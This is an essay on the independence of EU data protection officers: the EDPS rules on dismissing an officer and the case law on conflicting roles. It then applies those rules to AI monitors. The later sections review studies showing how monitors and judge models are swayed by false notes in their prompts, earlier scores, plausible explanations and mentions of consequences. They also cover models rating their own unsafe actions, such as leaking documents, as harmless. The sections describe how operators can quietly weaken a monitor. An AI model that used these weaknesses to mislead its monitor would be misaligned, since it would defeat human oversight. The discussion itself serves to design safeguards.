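An institution that wants to dismiss its officer must now send a complete request and tell the officer it has done so. It must explain why the officer no longer meets the requirements and attach the evidence, such as appraisals and internal correspondence. It must also promise to wait for the decision and to leave the officer's duties, access and resources unchanged until then. Without that promise, the institution could leave the officer unable to do the job while the request was pending.

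If the request is incomplete, the EDPS sets a deadline for correcting it and refuses consent if the institution misses it. Once the request is complete, the institution normally cannot add new arguments unless it learns of new facts or can justify raising the arguments late. This makes it harder for the institution to try one reason after another. The officer sees the intended decision and a summary of the reasons, and can respond before the decision becomes final. The EDPS normally decides within six weeks, but it may extend this by up to two periods of eight weeks, so a difficult case can take up to 22 weeks.

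The EDPS examines whether the officer lacks the necessary expertise or cannot perform the tasks, and whether the dismissal is a punishment for performing them. It will also consent to a dismissal if the institution shows objective and proportionate grounds that are unrelated to the officer's tasks and do not harm the independence of the role, directly or indirectly. The regulation does not clearly provide for this second ground, because it allows early dismissal only when the officer no longer meets the requirements for the job. The ground has a practical use, since an officer might commit serious misconduct unrelated to those tasks and still be able to give sound advice on data protection. It also means that someone must again judge the institution's motive, but an outside authority now does this while the officer is still in post.

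The EDPS can step in before a dismissal if removal is imminent, there is credible evidence of reprisals, or some other measure could harm the officer's independence. It then warns the institution that dismissing the officer without its consent would be unlawful. The rules also cover what went wrong at the defence agency. The EDPS will not give consent retroactively, and it will order an institution that dismissed an officer without consent to annul the dismissal and submit a proper request. Disobeying the order risks a fine of up to €25,000 per infringement and €250,000 a year. These sums are small for a large institution, so the order to annul probably matters more than the fine.

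The consent requirement does not cover the end of a term, because the rules define dismissal as ending an appointment early on the institution's initiative. An institution that dislikes its officer's advice can therefore wait until the term runs out and appoint someone else without anyone's consent.

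## Which other roles may an independent officer hold?

An employer may remove a data protection officer whose other work conflicts with the role. Article 38(6) of the GDPR bans conflicts of interests without defining the term. The Court of Justice set out a test in *X-FAB Dresden*, the case of FC, a works council chair who lost his role as data protection officer.

### The test in X-FAB Dresden

Germany's Federal Labour Court asked whether one person could be both officer and chair of the works council, and whether the answer depended on the chair's specific tasks within the council. The Court of Justice of the EU gave a general test and left the German judges to apply it to the works council chair.

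The court began with the wording of Article 38(6), which does not rule out any second job in advance. But an officer may not take on duties that "could impair the execution of the functions performed by the DPO". Because those functions include monitoring the controller, the officer must independently review the objectives and methods of the controller's data processing, and so cannot also determine them.

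The objective is the reason for processing the data, and the method is how the organisation does it. If a supermarket's head of marketing decides to record customers' purchases so that the store can send them coupons, and chooses how long to keep the records, she has determined both. These decisions belong to the controller, so an officer with the power to make them would be both exercising the controller's authority and checking it.

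National courts must decide each case on all its circumstances, especially the organisation's structure and its internal policies. Job titles are therefore an unreliable guide. For example, the head of IT may choose which customer data to collect in one company but only maintain the servers in another.

The court held that a conflict "may exist" where an officer determines the objectives and methods of data processing, but it did not say that this was the only kind. It also referred more broadly to duties that could impair the officer's work, which could include duties that involve no decisions about the data.

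### The works council chair

On 6 June 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled that X-FAB had been entitled to remove FC. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), when Thuringia's data protection authority raised doubts in September 2017, the parent company replied that his two roles were compatible and cited a 2011 judgment of the same court. In November the authority told the company that FC's appointment had never been valid and that failing to appoint an officer could cost up to €50,000. The companies removed him a week later.

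The judges held that the appointment had been valid, because a conflict of interests entitles the employer to revoke an appointment but does not make it void from the start. They applied the German law in force in 2017, before the GDPR took effect, and found that that law already contained the standard the Court of Justice had set out.

They also held that not every conflict justifies removal. An officer who is an employee monitors the working environment of everyone in the company, including his or her own. Officers also give advice and later check its results. The law accepts some self-review, since it allows employees to be officers and requires officers both to advise and to monitor. A conflict justifies removal only if it is serious enough to put the officer's independence in question, which is generally the case when the other job lets the officer shape how the organisation processes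 data.

FC's other job, on the works council, involved deciding how employees' data are used. German law limits the purposes for which a works council may use these data, but within those limits the council votes on which data to demand from the employer and what to do with them. It also chooses the software, decides who has access and sets the retention periods. The judges thought it irrelevant that the employer pays for the computers.

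The chair has no power to decide these matters alone, and the court left open whether an ordinary council member could be the officer. The chair's role in representing the council's decisions to the employer counted against FC. If the council voted to request a list of employees on long-term sick leave, FC would be bound as chair to present the request and explain how the council would protect the list. As officer, he would have to advise the employer neutrally on whether the request and the safeguards complied with data protection law. The judges regarded this conflict as structural and did not accuse FC of having favoured the council.

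The judgment's headnote calls the two roles incompatible without qualification. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's press release *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?* (2023) calls them only "typically" incompatible, which fits better with the Court of Justice's demand for a case-by-case assessment. The difference is probably small in practice, because a statute gives works councils their powers and those powers vary little between companies.

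### A department head who only advised

Regulators used a similar test years before *X-FAB Dresden*. In 2016 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, issued guidelines under which an officer could not hold a position that involved determining the purposes and means of processing. The guidelines listed chief executives and the heads of marketing, human resources and IT as likely examples.

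The Belgian authority applied them to Proximus, the country's largest telecommunications operator. *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (Ronco, Gerlach and colleagues, 2020) says the case began with a data breach that Proximus itself reported. The authority imposed no penalty for the breach, but while investigating it noticed that the company's data protection officer was also its director of audit, risk and compliance. On 28 April 2020, it fined Proximus €50,000 for this conflict of interest.

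Proximus argued that the director only advised and made no decisions about data processing. This argument has some appeal because an auditor or compliance director examines what other departments do and recommends improvements, much as a data protection officer does. The two jobs might therefore seem well suited to one person.

The argument failed because the director also ran three departments, which processed personal data for their own work. Van Asbroeck, Boardman and Rezzouk-Hammachi explain in *In-house DPOs* that the authority considered that the departments' manager determined the purposes and means of that processing. A compliance department that investigates suspected fraud, for instance, must decide whose emails to read and how long to keep them. The manager is responsible for those choices even if the department can only make recommendations to others. As officer, the same person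 would then have to judge whether those choices were lawful.

A&L Goodbody's *Belgian DPA issues €50,000 fine for DPO’s conflicting company roles* describes a second problem that the authority saw. As head of audit, the officer had a say in dismissing employees, who are supposed to be able to consult the officer in confidence. An employee who asked the officer about a colleague's misuse of customer data, and admitted to joining in, would be confessing to someone who could help dismiss her. The authority thought that combining the roles could endanger confidentiality, but it did not find a breach of the confidentiality rule.

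Van Asbroeck and colleagues read the decision as treating any head of a business department as conflicted by default. That would go further than the guidelines' list of examples, and after *X-FAB Dresden* a regulator has to look at what the manager actually decides. The result may often be the same, because it is hard to run a department that uses personal data without deciding something about how it uses them.

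The decision does not stop an officer from working in a compliance, legal or IT department. According to Ronco and colleagues, the officer must not have significant operational responsibility for the department's data processing. A company could therefore choose a more junior employee, but Van Asbroeck and colleagues warn that it may then be harder to show that the officer takes no instructions and reports to top management. Such an employee has fewer decisions of their own to defend, but is easier for a manager to pressure.

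Even a small task can involve the officer in making decisions when they should only advise. In May 2019 the Belgian authority considered a case about individuals' requests to delete their data. It held that the officer should advise the controller on such a request and leave the decision to the controller. It issued a warning but no fine.

Proximus did not appeal. The authority had found it seriously negligent, because the guidelines were available and a company of its size should have prepared for the GDPR. The fine was still tiny for a business with annual turnover of about €3.9 billion.

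### An officer who managed the companies he checked

*Interessenkonflikt des betrieblichen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (2022), from Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI), describes an officer whose other jobs were at different companies in the same group. He was the data protection officer of an online retailer's subsidiary and the managing director of two service companies, which handled customer service and carried out orders on the subsidiary's behalf. As officer, he had to check whether the two service companies followed data protection law, so he was checking his own management.

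Formally, the officer held no conflicting post at the company that appointed him. The test in *X-FAB Dresden*, decided five months later, covers this arrangement because it also applies to an officer who determines how a processor handles data for the controller. The Berlin authority advised corporate groups to check for such double roles, especially where one group company processes data for another.

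The fine was €525,000, more than ten times the Belgian one. The authority had already warned the company in 2021, and when it checked again in 2022 the same man was still the officer. It treated the breach during the nearly one year in between as intentional. It also took into account the group's turnover of hundreds of millions of euros, and reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and had ended the conflict during the proceedings. The fine was not yet final when the authority announced it.

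### Reviewing one's own work

An officer can have a conflict of interest without managing anybody. In its guidance for EU institutions, the EDPS gives the example of a part-time officer in the IT service who has to assess a system they designed. The same problem arises for an officer on the compliance team who has to assess compliance checks they designed.

Officers may also have a conflict of interest when they review data processing that they used to be in charge of. If the former manager of a staff database becomes the data protection officer, her first audit of the database will cover her own decisions. The EDPS does not say how long such a conflict lasts.

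These examples are hard to reconcile with the German court's point that officers inevitably check the results of their own advice. If a project team adopts all of the officer's suggestions when planning a new IT system, the officer may have shaped the system about as much as the engineer who designed it. Under the law, the engineer has a conflict of interest, while the officer is doing the job properly. The reason for the distinction is that somebody else had to consider the officer's advice, accept it and take responsibility for the result. But officers may be just as reluctant to find fault with their own recommendations as engineers are with their own designs, and the ban on conflicting roles does little to prevent this.

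The EDPS also bars an officer from representing the institution before the EU courts in any data protection case, even if the officer had no part in the processing. An advocate has to defend what the institution did, but an officer may have to tell the institution that it broke the law. The EDPS thinks appearing for the institution would damage the officer's independence in general and could change how colleagues see the officer. An employee with a complaint might hesitate to take it to someone who had recently argued the institution's side in court.

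For the same reason, officers should in principle not represent the institution in inquiries by the European Ombudsman or in formal staff complaints where data protection is at issue. This matters most for officers who also work in the legal service. The EDPS suggests they use a separate mailbox for their work as officer, so colleagues can tell which role they are advising in.

Other conflicts are personal and usually brief. Officers may request access to their own data, face disciplinary proceedings or have a team member under investigation. These conflicts don't make them unsuitable for the role, but someone else has to handle the matter.

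### Handing over to a deputy

The regulation for EU institutions does not provide for deputies, but the EDPS recommends that institutions appoint one to cover absences and conflicts of interest. An institution without a deputy should have a procedure for finding a substitute from inside or outside the institution. A deputy or substitute must have the same guarantees as the officer, including freedom from instructions and from conflicts of their own. Setting rules on when the officer has to step aside is the institution's job, because the law makes it, as the controller, responsible for preventing conflicts.

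If two institutions share an officer and one wants personal data from the other, the officer may have to advise on whether the transfer is necessary while owing a duty to both. The EDPS suggests leaving the assessment to an assistant or asking the officer of a third institution to make it.

A deputy is a less convincing solution when the conflict concerns the officer's own work. The EDPS accepts that officers may manage the staff who support them, so a deputy who reviews a database the officer designed could be reviewing his or her own manager's work. The officer may not give instructions about that review, but the deputy will go back to working for the officer afterwards. An officer borrowed from another institution would be freer to criticise, but would know less about the database.

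Using a deputy also works only if the officer's conflicts are occasional. A policy under which the officer would step aside from matters affecting their own department was discussed in the Proximus case, but it did not become part of the decision. Under that policy, an officer who ran three departments would have had to hand every question about them to a deputy, who would then have been the real officer for a large part of the company.

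### What separation costs

The person who designed a system usually knows its weaknesses best, but the ban on conflicting roles can exclude that person from reviewing it. In a large organisation, an independent officer can ask the designers about those weaknesses. In a firm of twelve people, everyone who understands the data may also help to decide how the firm uses them, and the firm would then have to pay an outside officer who must first learn the business. A&L Goodbody expected the Proximus decision to be especially difficult for small organisations, where officers often have other roles. Ronco and colleagues note that regulators will in practice consider a company's size, but the principles apply to every company with an officer, including one that appointed its officer voluntarily.

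A post on the blog ComplianceHub.Wiki goes further and calls the independence requirement practically pointless. It argues that officers cannot give orders and that they depend on the controller for their budget and information. It adds that the controller makes the decisions and bears the liability whether or not the officer is independent. The post instead favors stricter standards of expertise and a duty on controllers to respond formally to the officer's recommendations.

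The officer's lack of power supports the ban on conflicts more than it undermines it. The officer can only offer honest advice, and an officer who made the original decision may never object to it. A duty to respond formally to the officer would strengthen an independent officer's position, but a company director who is also the officer would be responding to himself.

The argument about expertise is stronger. A small firm might well be better off with a knowledgeable insider who has a minor conflict than with a cheap contractor who visits twice a year. The case-by-case test could allow this if the insider does not decide how the firm uses the data, but none of these decisions excuses a firm for lacking suitable staff.

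### Asper Biogene

ComplianceHub.Wiki's main example is Asper Biogene, an Estonian genetic testing company that suffered a leak of genetic and health data. The company had appointed its only management board member as its data protection officer. Estonia's data protection authority fined it €85,000, but a court cancelled the fine. ComplianceHub.Wiki takes this as a sign that the independence rule matters little in practice.

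However, €80,000 of the fine was for inadequate security and only €5,000 for the choice of officer, according to a reply by the authority's spokesperson to a journalist (Iro, 2025, *Media request*). We can therefore learn little about the rule on conflicts from the cancellation of the whole fine. The court agreed with the authority on that rule, finding that a board member who directs the company and determines the purposes and means of its data processing cannot also be an independent officer. The court regarded the breach as negligent, and took into account that the company had since appointed a qualified officer and improved its security.

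The authority was a party to the dispute, so it has an interest in presenting its defeat as a partial success. But ComplianceHub.Wiki, which wants the rule relaxed, reports the same finding. It says the court ended the proceedings because the company's guilt was minor and there was no public interest in pursuing the case. That decision concerned how serious the breach was and left the rule unchanged.

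The post also argues that weak security and criminal hackers caused the leak, not the officer's lack of independence. That may be true, since neither account shows that another officer would have prevented it. But the officer responsible for checking the company's security also ran the company. An independent officer could have objected to the security measures before the attack, though the director would have been free to ignore the objection.

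The outcome weakens the rule as a deterrent for small firms, because Asper Biogene appointed its own director as its independent officer, replaced him later and in the end paid no fine.

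## What would count as instructing or dismissing an AI monitor?

A rule that nobody may instruct an AI monitor looks impossible to obey. A data protection officer can work without instructions by relying on their own training and judgement, but a monitor is a model plus a prompt. Someone has to train it to read the record and tell it what to look for.

Data protection officers don't choose their own tasks. The GDPR lists them, and its ban on instructions covers only how the officer carries them out. Operators can draw a similar line for an AI monitor. The operator has to write the monitor's mandate, which is a general description of what to look for, and it sets and documents this in advance. But it interferes with the monitor if it tries to settle the verdict, which is the score the monitor gives a particular record.

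### Mandate and verdict

The same sentence in a monitor's prompt can be part of its mandate or interference with a verdict, depending on when and why it was added. Suppose the sentence says that agents may edit test files. If the operator wrote it in January for all its agents, it is a policy, though possibly a bad one. But suppose the monitor flags an agent on Monday for rewriting its tests, and the agent's team lead adds the sentence on Tuesday because of that flag. If the operator then runs the same record through the monitor again, the team lead has interfered with the verdict on her own agent. An outsider can tell the difference only if the operator dates every version of the mandate and keeps the one that applied when the agent acted.

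The comparison with officers is imperfect because legislators set an officer's tasks, whereas an operator writes the mandate for checking its own models and could make it too weak. Letting the operator set the mandate but not individual verdicts doesn't prevent this, but it does mean that a weak rule has to apply to every team and stay in writing, where critics can find it.

A clear mandate can also improve the monitor's verdicts. Coding agents often ask the user's permission before a risky action, and some products have a second model decide instead. That model must infer from the user's request what the agent may do. A request to "clean up the project", for instance, doesn't specify whether the agent may delete old code branches. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the checking model does better when the scope of the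 permission is explicit.

However, a monitor may not apply the mandate as written. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to judge whether users' requests were safe under a stated policy. Removing the policy hardly changed the models' accuracy, which suggests that they were mostly applying standards from their training. The researchers then changed the policy, for example by making every mention of sexual content unsafe and every mention of self-harm safe. On a set of requests in four languages, the new policies required different verdicts in over 15% of cases, but the models changed their verdicts in only about 5%.

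The models could follow the new definitions better than this suggests. They adapted more than twice as well when the researchers had them sort the same requests into classes "1" and "2", without mentioning safety. Training therefore sets part of a monitor's mandate, and nobody can read that part. An operator that switches to a new model may change the mandate even if it keeps the prompt word for word, so its records need to name both the model and the prompt.

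### Who can steer a verdict?

Whoever writes the prompt has the most direct influence over a monitor. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how a single sentence in the prompt affects judges, which are models that assess another model's work. The judges had tools to check whether an agent had completed its task. The researchers then added a false note to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident conclusion. This conclusion was always the opposite of the judge's own earlier verdict.

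Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as required, but failed the agent anyway. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models in the study likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

A note asserting an error moved the judge's verdict much further than a request to check for one. A rule modelled on the ban on instructions could therefore miss the more influential notes, because a lawyer would look for an order. For example, "Security has already cleared this session" orders nothing but could decide the case, while the order "Check whether the agent deleted the logs" is probably harmless. The EDPS's broad reading of "instruction", which includes indirect pressure, therefore suits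 monitors better than a ban on commands would.

Notes claiming failure generally did more damage than notes claiming success, except on a set of software repair tasks, where the reverse was true. This exception matters for monitors because they often read coding sessions and their operators have more reason to worry about false claims of success.

Even if the team whose model is under review doesn't control the monitor's prompt, it can supply background, such as the result of an earlier review. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes showing them an earlier score drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a separate test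 on a company's own data, showing the judge an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and flipped about 10% of correct judgements.

The scoring experiment used only low earlier scores, so it doesn't show how much a favourable one would help a team. The effect was also weakest for code review. But an earlier score could sway a monitor without anybody intending it, when a cheap first monitor passes its score to a stronger one. An operator that wants an independent second opinion can withhold the first score until the second monitor has given its own.

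Even the name of a source can affect a model's judgment. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite work by Germani and Spitale in which models' agreement with identical text fell from 95% to 15% when the stated source changed. A monitor usually does not need to know which team or company built the agent it is reading about.

The monitored model's own text can also influence the monitor's verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models assess answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. The judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, but about 30% when a plausible explanation came with it. Arguments written to persuade misled the judges no more than plain explanations did, so an agent could mislead a monitor without trying to. Two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers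 with an explanation than without one.

On average, the judges accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, without becoming clearly worse at telling them apart. The explanations had much the same effect as a higher threshold for flags, except that the judged model's text, not the operator, had raised it.

A monitor can't disregard the agent's text, because that text is the evidence. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the model that approves or blocks an agent's commands is prompted to treat commands, files and outputs as evidence and never to follow instructions in them. This covers orders but not plausible explanations. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that warning a judge to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall shift in its scores, though it improved accuracy somewhat on the company data. The remedies that Brown and colleagues tried weakened the false note's effect without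 removing it, and also lost some of the corrections that notes had produced.

Operators would do better to keep other people's conclusions out of the monitor's input. The monitor still needs facts, such as whether the user gave permission to delete a folder, ideally in a form it can check. These studies mostly tested judges of quality and correctness, so the effects on a monitor looking for misconduct could be larger or smaller.

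### What would dismissal or a penalty look like?

An operator can weaken a monitor without switching it off. Each of the following changes resembles something an employer might do to an officer, and the operator may have a good reason for making it.

| What the operator does | Closest equivalent for an officer | A legitimate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the monitor | Dismissal | A new model catches more misconduct |
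| Retrains it | Dismissal, with a successor under the same name | It misreads a new tool |
| Raises the threshold | Keeping reports from management | Reviewers can't keep up |
| Narrows what it sees | Denying access to files | The records contain private data |
| Ignores its flags | Disregarding advice | Reviewers checked and found nothing wrong |

Retraining may be the hardest to notice, because the monitor keeps its name and its place in the system. It can also make a monitor lenient without anyone asking for that. If an operator uses closed flags as training examples, and the team under review decides which flags to close as false, each inconvenient flag the team dismisses trains the monitor to let that conduct pass.

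Raising the threshold for flagging suppresses some of the monitor's flags without changing its judgement. Restricting what the monitor can see does affect its judgement, as hiding the agent's written reasoning would have done in the o3 case.

Ignoring flags is the least clear equivalent. A controller may lawfully reject an officer's advice after considering it, and an operator that reads a flag and disagrees has done much the same. But an operator that lets flags pile up unread has effectively dismissed the monitor while keeping the appearance of oversight.

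### Does it matter that a monitor fears nothing?

One objection to protecting an AI monitor from dismissal is that people need this protection because they have a living to earn, while a monitor has no salary or career.

In *Leistritz*, however, the CJEU tied the legal rule's purpose to the officer's tasks, not to job security in general. If a hospital replaces a strict officer with a lenient one, its patients lose the same protection whether or not the strict officer feared dismissal. The people who rely on a monitor are likewise worse off if its operator replaces it for being right.

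Selection can also have the same effect as fear of dismissal, even if the monitor never tries to please anybody. Suppose an operator tries five versions every quarter and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints from product teams. Teams complain about flags, including correct ones, but hardly ever about misses, because they rarely learn of them. After a year, the operator has selected for fewer flags four times. The remaining version may report everything it detects and still detect much less than the first one did.

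There is also some evidence that mentioning consequences can shift a model's verdict even when the model itself faces none. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the prompt added that low scores would lead to the judged model being retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to it being released to millions of people.

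The largest shift came from a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It marked 33.1% of subtly harmful responses as unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3% when the prompt mentioned wide release. If anything, a judge should be stricter in that situation. The researchers searched the model's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements for words about the consequences and found none, so a reader would probably not have noticed the influence.

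The effect was much clearer on one set of test cases, HarmBench, than on another, WildGuard, where one of the three judges mostly stayed the same or became slightly stricter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training may have left the models with a tendency to avoid conflict, but they did not test this explanation. The results still justify the simple precaution of not telling a monitor what its flags will lead to. An employer can't take this precaution with an officer, who already knows what consequences an unwelcome report might have.

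### Two monitors

Suppose an operator has 10,000 records, 20 of which contain misconduct, and can choose between two monitors.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad records caught | 18 | 10 |
| Bad records missed | 2 | 10 |
| False flags | 200 | 50 |
| Total flags | 218 | 60 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 8% | 17% |
| Accuracy over all records | 98.0% | 99.4% |

An operator that runs monitor A and wants to get rid of it can easily make the dismissal look like one for just cause. The operator can truthfully say that more than nine in ten of A's flags are false, and that monitor B is twice as precise, is more accurate overall, and gives reviewers 158 fewer flags to check. But B misses half the misconduct.

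The operator won't see that in its own figures after the switch. Reviewers only see the records the monitor flags, so in normal use nobody knows there were 20 bad ones. Confirmed misconduct falls from 18 cases to 10, and management might conclude that its agents are behaving better.

Choosing B could still be defensible. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per flag, checking A's flags takes about 55 hours and checking B's takes 15. The extra 40 hours uncover eight more bad records, or one for every five hours of review. That time is well spent if the agents are sabotaging security tools and perhaps wasted if they are breaking a minor formatting rule. But an operator that chooses B should have to state that it is accepting more missed misconduct in order to save time.

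To find out whether A is really incompetent, the operator needs a labelled test set, meaning records for which people have already established whether misconduct took place. Researchers can stage some of the misconduct so they know the answer. The set has to stay hidden from the team under review and from whoever adjusts the monitor. Otherwise they could tune a monitor to do well on these records and badly on everything else.

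A fair test also compares the monitors at the same rate of false flags. A flags about 2% of harmless records and B flags 0.5%, so the operator's choice of thresholds may explain part of the difference. The operator could raise A's threshold until A also produces 50 false flags. If A still catches 14 of the 20 bad records, it is the better monitor at that setting, and the complaint was about its threshold. If A catches six, B is better at that setting, and the operator has a sound reason to consider switching.

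A monitor's track record can help show whether an operator is dismissing it for incompetence or because its flags were unwelcome. If the monitor catches much less of the hidden misconduct than it did a year ago, the operator has grounds to dismiss it. If it performs as well as ever and the complaints about it began the week it flagged the company's most important model, the stated reason deserves suspicion.

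The test has to count misses separately, because overall accuracy can hide them. In the study by Cai and colleagues, explanations lowered the rate at which wrong answers were rejected by about 13 percentage points, while accuracy fell by less than two. The problem is worse when misconduct is rare. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate on these 10,000 records, more accurate than both A and B.

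With only 20 bad records in a test set, each one moves the catch rate by five points. The gap between 18 and 10 caught is unlikely to be luck, but a gap between 18 and 16 easily could be, so a useful set needs hundreds of bad records. A test set also contains only the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought to stage or managed to detect. The operator should report results for each kind, because a new monitor might match A overall while missing every case of one especially embarrassing kind.

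### Safeguards on changing a monitor

The easiest safeguard is to record the reasons for every change to the monitor before making it, along with who asked for it and the test results for both versions. People can invent reasons, but the EDPS's limit on late arguments makes this harder for EU institutions. Under a similar rule, an operator could not justify a change by citing false flags and then, when the test results contradicted this, argue instead that the monitor was too expensive.

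The record should compare each version with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor. If A catches 90% of misconduct and each of ten small updates loses 2% of what the previous version caught, the final version catches

$$0.90 \times 0.98^{10} \approx 0.74,$$

or 74%. No single update would have looked alarming.

The operator should also bear the burden of proof, since it has the records and both monitors. It can meet that burden more easily than an employer who replaces an officer, because it can run the old and new monitors on the same records, while an employer can't rerun the officer's last two years with someone else. This makes motive less important. If the new monitor catches as much misconduct of every kind at the same rate of false flags, even a bad motive has probably done little harm. If it catches less, the operator has to justify the loss, however good its intentions.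 The main expense is building and renewing the test set, which a small operator might struggle to afford.

Some reasons for dismissal that the law rejects for data protection officers would be acceptable for AI monitors. In its guidance for EU institutions, the EDPS rules out dismissing an officer because of reorganisation, abolition of the post or managerial preference. Applying this strictly to software could block ordinary upgrades. The guidance also requires an institution that wants to dismiss an officer over a conflict of interests to show that no other measure would solve the problem, and this requirement carries over better to monitors.

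An operator unhappy with A could likewise try a milder step first, such as having a second model recheck A's flags. If that model removed half of the false flags and lost one real case, 17 catches and 100 false flags would remain. Precision would rise to about 15%, close to B's, and the operator would catch seven more bad records than with B.

Outside consent is the strongest safeguard but also the slowest. Suppose an operator that processes 10,000 records a week wants to switch from B to A. Each week of waiting means eight more missed cases, or 48 over the EDPS's normal six weeks and 176 over its maximum of 22. The safeguard would then be protecting a bad monitor, and the CJEU does not allow job protection to shield a bad officer.

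Operators could avoid most of this delay if they needed consent only for changes that reduce what the monitor catches or sees. They could then add A immediately and ask for consent before removing B. Stricter monitoring can also do harm, because reviewers may miss the real flags among 2,000 false ones. An outsider should therefore at least be told about changes that make monitoring stricter and be able to review them later.

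While a request is pending, an operator can leave the old monitor unchanged, as EU institutions must do with an officer's role, and run the proposed successor beside it. Running both doubles the operator's computing bill and gives its reviewers more flags to read. The operator also needs a way to act in an emergency, such as when a faulty monitor pauses every session. It could suspend the monitor immediately, with the suspension lapsing after a few days unless whichever outsider handles the request agrees to extend it.

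Without such a deadline, a temporary measure could easily become permanent. By the time the EDPS reprimanded the European Defence Agency for dismissing its officer, a successor had the job. A change to a monitor should be much easier to undo, if the operator has kept an exact copy of the old model, prompt and settings.

These safeguards do little if nobody acts on the flags. A monitor's flags, like an officer's reports, should reach top management unedited, but no executive will read 218 of them for every 10,000 records. Somebody has to choose which ones to pass on, and could leave out the awkward ones.

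The operator can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what management will see. Management might receive every flag above a very high score, the number of flags each team has closed, and a random sample of the closed flags, rechecked by someone outside the team. Suppose a team has closed 150 flags as false, and a reviewer from another department rechecks a random 30 and finds that six were real. Then roughly 30 of the 150 were probably real, and management has learned, without reading all 150, that the team is dismissing valid flags.

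## Which other jobs would compromise an AI monitor?

An operator that already pays for one capable model will be tempted to give it several jobs. An agent can review a patch it has just written, and a model that is good at spotting misconduct could also plan the work, score the monitored model during training or stop dangerous commands. Data protection law provides a test for such combinations, since data protection officers may not determine the objectives and methods of the work they review.

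This test is harder to apply to a model than to a person. An employee who designs a database and later audits it remembers designing it, but a model can do the two jobs in separate sessions, and the second may contain no record of the first. If a conflict comes from the session, a new session removes it, but if it comes from the model itself, only a different model helps.

### Checking one's own work

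An agent that checks its own work clearly fails the legal test, because it chose the method it now has to judge. Developers still use this arrangement. Coding agents often review their own changes, and a follow-up question in the same session takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the record.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the action appears to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping the action the same and changing how the model encountered it. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new session, and the model rated it on a ten-point scale. In the "same-turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it within one response. In the "previous-turn" version, the action appeared in the conversation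 as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.

The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. In one task, the models fixed bugs from real software projects and rated whether their patches were correct. The researchers checked the patches by running the projects' own tests. In another task, the researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged insecure practices. They kept the patches that followed these comments and asked the models how risky each was and whether to approve it. Further tests covered an office agent that could leak confidential emails, 200 computer-use scenarios with phishing messages and fake virus warnings, and simpler questions about ethics and facts.

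On the bug fixes, the researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. It was 0.99 in a new session, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. The model therefore ranked about 11 pairs in 100 wrongly in the same-turn version, compared with one in 100 in a new session. The drop came mostly from faulty patches, whose ratings rose more than those of correct ones.

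In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Some verdicts reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 in a new session, but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in which a monitor rated its own action as riskier were five to ten times less common.

The bias often disappeared when another model had produced the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Sonnet's own. Telling a model in a new session that it had written a patch also had little effect, typically leaving its average rating within half a point of the others. The bias depended on the model finding its own work in its own earlier message. Letting the model reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

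Exceptions included the 200 computer-use scenarios, where ratings also shifted although none of the tested models had produced the actions. When models rated essays they had not written, the direction of the shift varied. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient on average towards essays presented as its own, while Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were much shorter than the sessions agents now run.

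An operator could easily miss the problem by testing a monitor on stored records of other models' actions. The monitor may achieve an AUROC of 0.99 in that test but only 0.89 when deployed to review its own actions. A hidden test set can reveal this drop only if it includes actions the monitor has just taken itself, in the format the operator will use in deployment.

### Favouring one's own answers

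Self-attribution bias changes how a model rates a single action, whereas self-preference appears when a model compares two pieces of work and picks its own. The model may pick its own simply because that work is better.

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that leading models could recognise their own text and favoured it, and that models that were better at recognising their text favoured it more. According to the history in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), further training strengthened both tendencies. However, the tests used news summaries, and people can reasonably disagree about which of two summaries is better.

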